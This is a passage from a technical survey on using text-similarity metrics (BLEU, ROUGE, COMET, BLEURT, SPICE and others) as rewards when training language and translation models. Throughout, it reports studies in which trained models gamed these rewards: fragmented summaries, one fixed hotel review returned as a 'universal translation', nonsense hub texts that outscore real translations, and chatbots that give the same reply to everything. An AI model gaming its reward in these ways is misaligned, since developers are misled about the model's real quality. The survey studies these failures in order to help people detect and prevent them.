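The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the worst ratings. Its summary of a report on a Formula 1 race starts well but breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ends with "in" and "and" as separate sentences. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from ordinary training scored 41.6.

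Such fragments are rewarded because an added word raises F1 on average if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. This model's average ROUGE-L was 39.08, so another word was worth adding if it had about a 20% chance of extending the matching sequence. Words like "in" and "and" can easily reach that. The summaries were even worse when the reward was ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. Almost all of them ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

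Mixing in ordinary training lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points but produced the best ratings of the three. On *New York Times* articles, the mixture lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Unlike ROUGE, next-word training penalises text that no journalist would write.

Captions trained on CIDEr-D broke off in a similar way. Rennie and colleagues, whose captioning results made CIDEr a popular reward, found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the early gains, despite clipping and the length penalty. Adding such a fragment to a caption that is two words too short raises its score by about 6% through the length factor. The words are so common that they have little weight, so they barely lower the score if they don't match. The researchers fixed this by counting the end of the sentence as a word. The last word of a complete caption, followed by the ending, then matches the references,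 while "with a" followed by the ending matches nothing.

BLEU can also fall when translations improve. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) describes a model that edits the output of translation systems to make it more natural. People preferred the edited versions for all three language pairs, but BLEU dropped on test sets whose references were translations of original source texts. Translators often stay close to the wording of the source, and a metric that counts n-grams shared with their translations favors systems that do the same. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) reports that several metrics agree better with human judgment when people first paraphrase the references. A reward based on overlap with references therefore also encourages a model to match their style.

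### Whether the reward caused the gains

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues suspected that many reported gains were unrelated to the reward. They argued that REINFORCE tends to make a model's most likely next words even more likely regardless of the reward, and that this alone can improve translations.

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and either choice gets a reward of 1, with no baseline. When the model samples the first word, a REINFORCE step of size 1 raises that word's logit by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. When it samples the second word, the logits move by 0.9 in the opposite direction. The average change is zero, but the likelier word gains nine times out of ten. The same context rarely appears more than a few times in a translation model's training, so in most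 contexts the model never samples the less likely word, and the likelier word only gains probability.

Choshen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 next-word distributions from a real translation model. After a single training step with a constant reward, the average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.90 to 2.85. In a full German–English training run with BLEU as the reward, it fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Training with a constant reward instead of BLEU raised BLEU scores by a similar amount. In further simulations, training was likely to make the best word the most probable only if that word already ranked second or third.

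In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) studied the question again under more conditions, including adapting a model to a new kind of text. They found evidence against the claim that the reward is irrelevant, and showed that results depend on how much the model explores and how the rewards are scaled. Given the earlier finding, a rise in BLEU is still weak evidence that a reward works, even when BLEU is the reward.

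Under GRPO, a constant reward changes nothing, but random rewards do still change the model, so they are the appropriate control today.

### BLEU with modern language models

Chang and colleagues ran that control in *BLEUBERI*, which provides the best evidence that BLEU can work as a reward. Their case starts from BLEU's 74.2% agreement with human preferences. The best reward model scores 77.6% in the paper's results section but 75.6% in its introduction, so BLEU may trail by only 1.4 points rather than 3.4. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

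Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with reference answers from people and language models. They scored the untrained model's answers with BLEU and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, using eight samples per prompt. A language model graded the resulting answers on four general instruction-following benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

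| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, trailed it by more on Qwen2.5-3B, and worked slightly better on Llama. Random rewards did little for Qwen2.5-7B and harmed Qwen2.5-3B, so BLEU itself must account for most of the gain.

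BLEU compares less favorably with supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the references. One pass of supervised training beat BLEU on Llama, with far fewer update steps than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised training the same 1,250 steps as GRPO, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and practically tied with it on Llama. A BLEU reward has to beat supervised training because anyone who has good references can use them for supervised training, which needs no sampling during training.

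Chang and colleagues looked for gaming and found little. Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Both raters were co-authors, though they had not seen any outputs before. An automatic fact-checking method rated the BLEU-trained model's answers more factual than the other trained models' on two of three sets of questions, and about as factual as those of the model trained with a reward model on the third. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the model trained with a reward model scored 67.2.

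The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller Qwen model began 52% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU can hardly have rewarded it. Qwen models trained with the reward model began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies the model already had. An extra word at the start of a long answer barely changes BLEU, so the reward does little to discourage the habit.

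The references are one likely reason BLEU worked here and not in 2016 or 2017. With 1,000 training prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 on the original references and 42.4 on references written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro left it at 34.6, almost where it started. Gemini is a strong model, but its answers averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512. Against a reference of 670 tokens, the brevity penalty is 0.29 for an answer of 300 tokens and 0.71 for one of 500. That difference in length alone would more than double the reward, which may have outweighed differences in content.

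The choice of prompts mattered just as much. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave a score of 45.3, a random 1,000 gave 40.7, and the easiest 1,000 gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. On hard prompts, the untrained model sometimes did not attempt the task. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced an unrelated programming exercise with some Korean in it. BLEU easily separates such an answer from a relevant one, but when all the samples are reasonable, differences in BLEU depend more on wording.

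A capable starting model also limits what the reward can reinforce, because GRPO reinforces only the policy's own samples, and a modern language model seldom writes strings of fragments like those in the 2017 summaries. The answers are also longer. A text of several hundred words contains hundreds of short word sequences, so a single unlucky phrase affects its score less than it would in a one-sentence translation. These explanations fit the results, but Chang and colleagues did not test them separately.

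The training was also short. The run with 1,000 hard prompts took about 250 steps and scored 45.3, while the main run took 1,250 steps on 5,000 prompts and scored 44.6. The larger set includes easier prompts, so the two runs don't show whether longer training helps or harms. They also aren't evidence that BLEU would remain a useful reward in a run ten times as long.

How closely a reward matched human preferences poorly predicted how well the policy trained on it scored. BLEU matches human preferences better with five references than with one, but training with five gave a score of 44.2, below the 45.3 from the original single references. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score matched human preferences better than either alone, but training on it gave 43.9. Across five models used to write references, the correlation between this match and the trained policy's score was 0.34, which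 means little with five data points.

BLEU can also stabilize a reward model. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate video subtitles, using a reward model that distinguished strong translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy. The policy learned to add content that was not in the source, and the reward kept rising after GPT-4o's ratings had begun to fall. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the reward model on the policy's latest outputs and also trained it to predict BLEU scores. They did not use BLEU directly, because references can contain errors and give only one of many good wordings.

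### String similarity as a reward for code

In software repair, too, a reward can measure either how closely a patch resembles a known fix or whether it works. SWE-RL (2025) trained a language model to fix bugs by comparing the text of its patch (the lines to remove and add) with the one the project's developers had adopted. The reward was a string similarity between 0 and 1, with a penalty for badly formatted answers. This method requires no working copy of the software, so any public record of a bug and its fix can serve as training data. It also gives partial credit when no sample solves the problem.

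Much of that credit can come from unchanged lines. A patch usually includes a few to show where the edit belongs. Suppose the developers' patch has three unchanged lines, one removed line, one added line and three more unchanged lines, all equally long. A model that edits the right line in the wrong way matches seven of the eight lines and earns 0.875. If the reward compared whole files of 200 lines, leaving the bug in place would earn 0.995.

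Under GRPO, credit that every sample receives has no effect, but the reward can mislead training when samples edit different places. A correct fix in another function may share almost no lines with the developers' patch and score near zero, while the wrong edit in the expected place still gets 0.875. Training then favors finding the line that the developers changed, whether or not the new code works. Finding that line is a useful part of fixing a bug, which helps explain how such a reward can improve a model at all.

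Later systems for training coding agents generally run the project's tests and reward a patch that passes them. A correct fix earns full credit wherever in the code it is made, and unchanged lines earn nothing. But someone has to build an environment in which each project runs, and a group of patches provides no training signal if they all fail. A model can also write code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. String similarity remains an option for projects whose tests are missing or can't be run.

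## Rewarding similar meaning: embeddings and trained text metrics

"Snow delayed the train by two hours" is a good translation, but it earns almost nothing for word overlap because it paraphrases the reference. To credit such paraphrases, researchers built metrics that compare meaning, either by comparing embeddings or by training networks to predict human quality ratings. When researchers trained translation models on one of these metrics at a time, training on BERTScore or COMET left the translations largely intact, but models trained on BLEURT or BARTScore gave the same sentence for hundreds of different inputs.

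### Comparing whole sentences

The simplest semantic reward turns the output and the reference into one embedding each, u and v, and computes

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts can score high without sharing any words. But the reward reflects only the differences that the network has learned to represent, and a designer can't work these out from the formula, as they could with BLEU.

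In *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) used a related reward for German–English translation. They trained a network on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and rewarded each translation with the predicted rating divided by five. People rated "A panda bear is eating some bamboo" and "A panda is eating bamboo" at 4.2, and "A man is playing a guitar" and "A girl is playing a guitar" at 2.8. A translation that gets the person wrong would therefore receive a reward of 0.56 even if the network predicted human ratings perfectly.

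Training with the semantic reward raised BLEU by 1.0 to 2.5 points on four test sets. Because BLEU was not the reward, this is some evidence of real improvement, but a model trained on GLEU, a word-overlap score, gained more BLEU on all four. The model trained with the semantic reward also produced sentences that did not end properly. Yasui and colleagues had removed the end-of-sentence marker before scoring, so the model got no useful feedback on when to stop. They called the results inconclusive because the model rarely paraphrased.

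Embedding rewards came back into use with large language models. The 2026 work on low-resource languages sets the cosine to zero below a threshold and rescales it above that threshold. Under GRPO, the rescaling has no effect in a group where every sample clears the threshold, because GRPO standardises the rewards. The threshold matters when some samples fall short. Suppose four samples have cosines of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Without a threshold, the sample at 0.45 has an advantage of +0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, its advantage is −0.58, the same as for the two worse samples. The threshold removes the reward for text that merely shares a topic with the reference, but it also removes the reward for small improvements to poor samples that remain below it.

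An embedding reward could also train an agent to predict its next observation, such as the web page that a click will open. The page that opens is the reference, so nobody has to write one. But a new page often repeats most of the old one, so the agent may score high by just copying the old page. The designer can reduce this problem by comparing only the text that changed. If the same click can lead to several different pages, the reward also favors a blend of them over any page that could really appear.

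### BERTScore and repeated words

BERTScore keeps a separate embedding for each token. Let the output's embeddings be a₁, …, aₘ and the reference's be b₁, …, bₖ. Precision matches every output token with its nearest counterpart in the reference:

P = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Recall does the same for every reference token, and F1 combines the two. A token's embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different embedding in a text about rivers than in one about loans.

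BERTScore lets several output tokens match the same reference token, which BLEU's clipping prevents. Suppose, for simplicity, that identical words have a cosine of 1 and any two different words have a cosine of 0.5. The table gives F1 against the reference "The train was two hours late because of snow", first with BERTScore's matching and then with a rule that lets each word match only once.

| Output | Nearest match | One-to-one match |
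|---|---|---|
| The train was two hours late because of snow | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The train was two hours late because of snow snow snow snow | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| The train had two hours of delay from snow | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The train had two hours of delay from snow snow snow snow | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Under nearest matching, repeating "snow" raises the paraphrase's score and leaves the perfect translation's score unchanged. Each extra "snow" is a perfect match, so it raises precision whenever precision is below 1 and doesn't affect recall. Real embeddings vary with context, so the repeated words match slightly less than perfectly.

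In *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, Jin and Gildea paired tokens one to one instead of matching each token to its nearest counterpart. A standard algorithm finds the pairs with the highest total similarity, and leftover tokens add nothing to the reward. They trained a 60-million-parameter model to turn graphs of a sentence's meaning into English. The reward supplied 30% of the training signal, and ordinary next-word training supplied the rest.

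| Training | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| With BLEU reward | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| With BERTScore-style reward | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| With one-to-one reward | 37.65 | 57.01 |

The one-to-one reward scored highest on these and two other metrics, none of which it had optimised directly. It beat the BLEU reward on BLEU. Greedy matching did worse than using no reward. Jin and Gildea computed both semantic rewards from the model's own lowest-level token embeddings instead of BERT's, so the comparison isn't a direct test of standard BERTScore.

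The paper offers thin evidence that repetition caused the difference. It cites an output in which the model trained with greedy matching repeats "bacterium", but the one-to-one model's version of that sentence also uses the word twice. The scoring flaw follows from the formula, but how much it contributed to the lower results is less clear.

### Training translation models on one metric at a time

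A trained metric learns from human ratings which differences matter. BLEURT predicts a rating from the output and the reference, and COMET also uses the source sentence. BARTScore needs no ratings. It uses the probability that a language model would generate one text from another, on the theory that a model is more likely to generate good text.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, compared these metrics as rewards. They first trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then continued training each model on one metric at a time, using minimum risk training. For each source sentence, this method takes a set of candidate translations, here 12 found by beam search, which looks for the model's likeliest outputs. If Δ(y, r) is the loss of candidate y against reference r, training lowers

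Σ P(y) · Δ(y, r)

by shifting probability towards candidates that score well. The table shows the changes for English to German at the point where the training metric peaked. UniTE is another metric trained on human ratings.

| Training metric | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
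| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. BLEU started at 28.4, so after training on BLEURT or BARTScore, the models' output shared almost nothing with the references.

The model trained on BLEURT gave nearly the same output, a German hotel review, for 1,075 of the 3,003 sentences in a test set, or 36%. The review praises the hotel's location and obliging staff, then repeats the praise. One version appeared 689 times, and another that differed in one capital letter appeared 386 times. The German is flawed and includes the invented word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT still scored the text at 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence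 wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations.

Using BARTScore as the reward led to a cruder exploit. In German-to-English translation, the two most common outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, and together they appeared 278 times.

The collapse under BLEURT came late. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 training steps, while COMET and BERTScore peaked after 550 and 100 when each was used as the reward. Before the collapse, training on BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE scores, though BLEU and BERTScore fell, so someone who tested the model only at that stage would have seen a mostly successful run.

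The effect of training on BLEURT also depended on translation direction. Other metrics dropped severely when models translated out of English, but not when they translated into it. For German to English, BLEURT peaked after 100 steps and the other metrics stayed steady. Training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in every direction. But using BLEURT as a reward does not always cause a collapse out of English. COMET rose when Ichihara's group used BLEURT to reward agreement among a model's own samples.

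Training with COMET as the reward lowered BLEU to about 24.2. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards translations that had the right meaning but used different words from the reference. UniTE rose by about 10%, which is consistent with that explanation, but UniTE and COMET build on the same pretrained network, and Yan's group found that scores from such metrics tend to rise and fall together. Among metrics built on other networks, BLEURT rose by 1.7% and BERTScore fell by 3.0%. These figures rule out a collapse in translation quality, but they don't show that the translations improved.

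### Why the universal translations appeared

Training can settle on a universal translation only if the model can produce it and the metric scores it highly. Yan and colleagues traced the model's ability to produce one to the English–German training data, which contains many near-identical hotel reviews. These reviews made it easy for the model to generate phrases about clean rooms and friendly staff regardless of the source text.

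For the second condition, they hypothesize that BLEURT may have absorbed the same bias, since it learned partly from synthetic sentence pairs and its data came from translation corpora of the same kind. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT without hotel reviews.

For BARTScore, they blame the scoring method, which is based on generation probability and so favors text that is easy to predict, such as a repeated word. Changing the direction of comparison did not remove the problem. When they rewarded only the probability of the reference given the output, the model found universal suffixes, which are strings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

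Their remedy was to bring information about individual words back into training. One version mixes the reward with ordinary next-word training:

L = λ · L_reward + (1 − λ) · L_next-word

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEURT training no longer collapsed. Word-based metrics held steady and the trained metrics rose. The other version combines two metrics. Pairing BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, and the COMET pairing raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. COMET doesn't compare words directly, which suggests that adding a second metric can be enough, even without word matching. The hotel review gets a high BLEURT score but a very low COMET score, so training on both gives a model little incentive to produce it.

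Yan's group checked for identical outputs by computing the entropy of the output frequencies. The human references scored 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically all of them differ. Training on BLEURT alone lowered the entropy to 6.58, as if the model had only about 96 equally common outputs. Both combinations restored it to 11.55. The check counts two texts as different even if only one capital letter has changed, so it could miss a model that varies a stock sentence slightly each time.

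### A nonsense text that outscores real translations on COMET

Although COMET survived these runs, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) found a universal translation for it by direct search in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*. The term "hub text" comes from hubs, which are items whose embeddings are close to those of very many unrelated items.

Deguchi and colleagues first adjusted an embedding, rather than text, until COMET gave it the highest average score over a set of translation examples. They then trained a network to turn embeddings back into sentences, generated 1,024 candidates and kept the best. Finally, they tried every token in COMET's vocabulary of 250,000 at each position in that sentence and kept whichever raised the average score most. For English to Japanese, this replaced 140 tokens and took under two hours on eight GPUs.

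The result is a jumble of Japanese, Chinese, Czech, Burmese and Thai. It was tested on new sentences against M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters. The chrF scores in the table measure overlap in short runs of characters.

| Task and output | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese, M2M100 | 71.4 | 21.4 |
| English–Japanese, one hub text | 79.1 | 2.7 |
| English–German, M2M100 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
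| English–German, one hub text | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The English-to-Japanese hub text scores 91.7 as a translation of "But the new ones cover that area just fine." Deguchi and colleagues later found similar texts for CLIP, a model that compares text with images.

Reinforcement learning is much less likely to find such a text than a search over the whole vocabulary, because a policy must sample an output before training can reinforce it, and a translation model hardly ever mixes five languages in one sentence. Training would also have steered away from the fluent Japanese sentence where the token search started, since it scored only 61.3, well below the real translations. A strong model has less to gain from such a text. On the 2023 English–Japanese test set, the hub text scored 83.1 and the best translation system scored 88.2.

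None of this guarantees safety, because the optimised embedding scored 93.2 on that test set, above every system, so a text that beats even good translations may exist. A policy could also game the metric with a phrase that raises the score of only a particular kind of sentence, which would be easier to reach by small steps than a text that works everywhere.

### Dialogue models that always give the same reply

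In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses in metrics by training the chatbot Blenderbot to score well on them. They used each of six metrics as the reward on three sets of conversations. These metrics score a reply using the conversation but no reference, so they are not similarity rewards, but most are trained networks like BLEURT and COMET. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and examined the run with the highest reward.

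In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot settled on one fixed reply, which outscored the human replies in 12 of those 13 cases. When trained on everyday dialogues with a metric called MAUDE, it answered everything with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" That reply scored 0.985, while human replies averaged 0.898. In the other five combinations, the chatbot copied parts of the conversation or inserted words from it into a template.

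Most of the fixed replies are fluent and friendly, and would suit some conversations. They resemble the consensus outputs that averaging over references favors. But on two of the three sets of conversations, training on the metric ATT led to strings of asterisks, exclamation marks and swear words. One of these strings scored 0.813, compared with 0.0024 for human replies.

Training did not always find the worst flaw in a metric. On the everyday dialogues, training against one metric produced a fixed reply that scored 0.505, but copying the conversation scored 0.811, twice the score of the human replies. A training run that looks acceptable doesn't show that a metric is sound, because another run, or a longer one, could still find the higher-scoring trick.

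### Labelling errors, spurious correlation and shifts in the data

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways a trained reward comes to overrate bad outputs. They built an example of each using Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A model completed a partly filled grid, and its reward was another network's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid.

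**Labelling errors.** Pang and colleagues trained a reward network on a million grids, half of them valid. They labelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) as valid and made these the only grids that ended in 7. The network was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried as valid. When they trained a model with this reward, about 85% of its grids came to end in 7. The reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share never reached 15%. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

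**Spurious correlation.** A feature can correlate with quality in the ratings without causing it. In a second set of grids, nearly all the invalid ones had a repeated number among their last nine. The network was 99.9% accurate, and the model learned to avoid repeats in those positions. Of its grids without such repeats, 92.8% were still wrong, and these earned an average reward of 0.98.

The same thing happened with real translations. Pang's group trained a network on Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors, then used it to reward a translation model for each word that looked error-free. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, which had been 23.1 before training, never exceeded 21.0. In another run,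 the model favored "conduct", which was rare in the data but usually correct. A sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus became "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". Suppressing one such word might only lead the model to another that is harder to notice.

As the policy changes, it writes texts unlike any that people rated. In the third Sudoku experiment, all rated grids ended in 1. The network wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Training again pushed the reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the grids were valid. In a summarisation experiment, the reward estimated whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles. The shortest rated summary had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained model's summaries had at most two, since texts that short contain almost nothing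 that could contradict the articles.

BLEURT's rating data also has a gap: only 58 of its 247,157 translations were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-word runs repeated. Pang and colleagues used a smaller version of BLEURT as the reward for training a German–English translation model, and the score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. Early in training, highly repetitive translations of long passages scored 42.7 on average, while those with little repetition scored 42.3. The reward didn't discourage repetition, and repetition increased during training even with a large KL penalty.

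Yan's group saw no collapse under BLEURT when translating from German to English. This is compatible with the result from Pang's group, which used different data and looked only at passages of more than 180 tokens. An average over mostly short sentences would hide the problem in passages that long.

A shift in the data probably also helps explain the hotel reviews and the COMET hub. The metric learns from human ratings of translation systems' output, and a working system almost never translates a news sentence as praise for a hotel. The metric therefore has few examples from which to learn to score such output low.

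### Whether semantic metrics reduced gaming

Gehrmann writes that metrics that compare meaning "led to significantly reduced reward-hacking", because models no longer produced relevant words without fluent context. Gehrmann cites three studies for this. In one of them, by Yasui's group, training with a semantic reward raised BLEU but also produced unfinished sentences, and the study included no human evaluation.

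The claim holds for some metrics and fails for others. Training on COMET did not produce the strings of fragments that training on ROUGE did in 2017, and BERTScore caused no visible harm in Yan's comparison. But BLEURT and BARTScore led to worse failures than any reported for word overlap. The 2017 summary of a Formula 1 race was broken but still about the race, whereas the hotel review has nothing to do with its source. BLEU was the safest reward in Yan's comparison, but it was useless because the earlier training had already selected the model with the best BLEU.

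Gaming a word-overlap metric tends to produce broken sentences, which a reader notices without seeing the source. With semantic metrics, the result can be a fluent sentence with the wrong content, which is harder to spot when read alone but easy to catch by counting how often the same output appears.

### Translation models trained on COMET-type rewards since 2025

Developers still have reasons to choose a trained metric over a language model as judge. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), from the annual Conference on Machine Translation, reports that large language models are good at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics do better on single segments, which is closer to what a reward has to score. Gehrmann tested the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations.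 It picked the translation that people preferred in 86% of English-to-Chinese cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. But for Chinese to English, COMETKiwi picked the preferred translation in 59% of cases, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to compare a BLEU reward, a COMETKiwi reward and the sum of the two. COMETKiwi scores a translation using only the source and no reference, which means a poor reference can't affect the score, but also that it isn't strictly a similarity reward. They used XCOMET, a related metric that does use references, as a check. The table gives the results for English to Chinese with the 7-billion-parameter model.

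| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

With COMETKiwi as the only reward, the model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both trained metrics, but its BLEU was 15.6 points lower. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift in style towards the meaning of the source and away from the wording of the reference. The same scores could also result from mild gaming, because XCOMET comes from the same family as the reward and may share its flaws. The 3-billion-parameter model, which started out much weaker, improved its BLEU from 15.90 to 24.32 under the same reward.

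The sum of both rewards looks like the safer choice. It led to a higher BLEU score than the BLEU reward alone for both model sizes and in both directions, and it kept most of the gain on the trained metrics. This agrees with Yan's finding that a word-based metric and a trained one work well together. The mixed reward also did better than imitation on English–Japanese, which was not in the training data. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 68.49 on XCOMET, compared with 65.39 for one trained to reproduce the references.

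Feng's group also trained multilingual models with COMET-22 as the reward, the same version for which Deguchi's group found a hub text. Scores rose steadily across languages during one pass over the data, including for Icelandic and Norwegian. Evidently, a hub text doesn't prevent a short training run from making progress.

Organisers of translation competitions now distrust high metric scores. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and says that human evaluation will replace them. The researcher José Maria Pombal explains in Slator's *Unbabel Tackles Metric Bias in AI Translation* that a model optimised with a metric inherits the metric's biases and then scores much higher on it. This also happens when developers use the metric only to filter training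 data. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a family of translation models, calls XCOMET and COMETKiwi unreliable for certain phenomena. The models' developers therefore had multilingual experts rate translations as well, concentrating on passages marked in advance as error-prone.

These metrics can differ greatly from human judgment on informal language. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compares them with human ratings of meaning, cultural fit and format on 1,444 Chinese–English pairs from social media. The correlation with human ratings was 0.212 for COMETKiwi, 0.055 for XCOMET and −0.115 for BERTScore. For such posts, a developer who trained on COMETKiwi and checked the result with XCOMET would have a weak reward and a check that barely correlates with human ratings.

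## Rewarding overlap of facts and graphs

Rewards based on facts are easier to inspect than trained metrics such as COMET. A program turns the output and the reference into two lists of facts, then computes precision, recall or F1 from the number that match. The facts can be points of criticism, medical findings, or the objects and links in a graph. A paraphrase can get a full score, and anyone can print the two lists to see the reasons for a score. Models trained on such rewards have still produced padding, repetition and strings of keywords.

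### One caption through SPICE

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares captions by their scene graphs, which record the objects in a sentence, their attributes and the relations between them. A grammar parser works out which words depend on which, and nine rules turn the result into a graph. For example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six facts: (girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis) and (girl, on top of, court).

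Two facts match if all their words are the same apart from grammatical endings, or are synonyms in the WordNet database, so a fact with one wrong word earns nothing. The SPICE score is the F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of facts in the two captions. The table shows hand-calculated scores for four captions against the sentence above, assuming that the parser makes no mistakes and that "woman" and "girl" don't count as synonyms.

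| Caption | Facts | Matches | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl standing on a tennis court | 5 | 4 | 0.73 |
| A young woman standing on top of a tennis court | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A giraffe standing on top of a green field | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| The reference, written twice in a row | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

The giraffe caption shares the phrase "standing on top of a" with the reference, so word-overlap metrics score it highly, but SPICE gives it zero. The second caption changes only one noun but loses all four facts that involve the girl. The repeated phrase in the last caption doesn't lower its score, because SPICE keeps one entry for each kind of object, so the repetition adds no facts.

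When an image has several reference captions, SPICE merges their graphs, and the result usually contains more facts than one ordinary caption could cover. Suppose the merged graph has 20 facts. A caption with six facts, all correct, scores 12/26, or 0.46. A rambling caption with 14 facts, ten of them correct, scores 20/34, or 0.59, even though half of its eight extra facts are wrong.

A model can game this reward through the parser or the matching rule. The parser can recover good facts from broken text, and training can exploit that. It can also misread a good sentence. For "white dog swimming through river", the survey *Video Description* (2018) describes a possible error in which the parser labels "swimming" as an object and "dog" as an attribute, which would ruin the score. The matching rule determines whether repetitions, near misses and vague statements earn credit. Even with a perfect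 parser and matching rule, the score wouldn't reflect how the text reads, because the graph doesn't record it.

Anderson and colleagues foresaw that a model could raise its SPICE score by naming objects, attributes and relations while ignoring grammar. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where captions might not be well formed, but left it out by default to keep the metric simple. The omission did no visible harm on captions from existing systems. Across 15 competition entries and a set of human captions, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr.

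### Captions trained on SPICE and SPIDEr

Liu and colleagues then trained a captioning model on SPICE alone, starting from one that had learned to predict the next word of human captions. They estimated the value of each word the model chose by having it finish the caption several times and averaging the scores.

For a photograph of a red and yellow fire truck, the trained model's caption begins with a red double-decker bus and ends "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on". For a photograph of people playing a video game, it mentions a Nintendo Wii remote, a correct detail that the starting model had missed, but puts a man in a chair twice. All four SPICE-trained captions printed in the paper are 30 words long, the length at which the researchers cut captions off. The model had apparently not learned to stop, because the scoring rule does not penalize repeated objects and every further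 phrase is another chance to match something in the merged graph.

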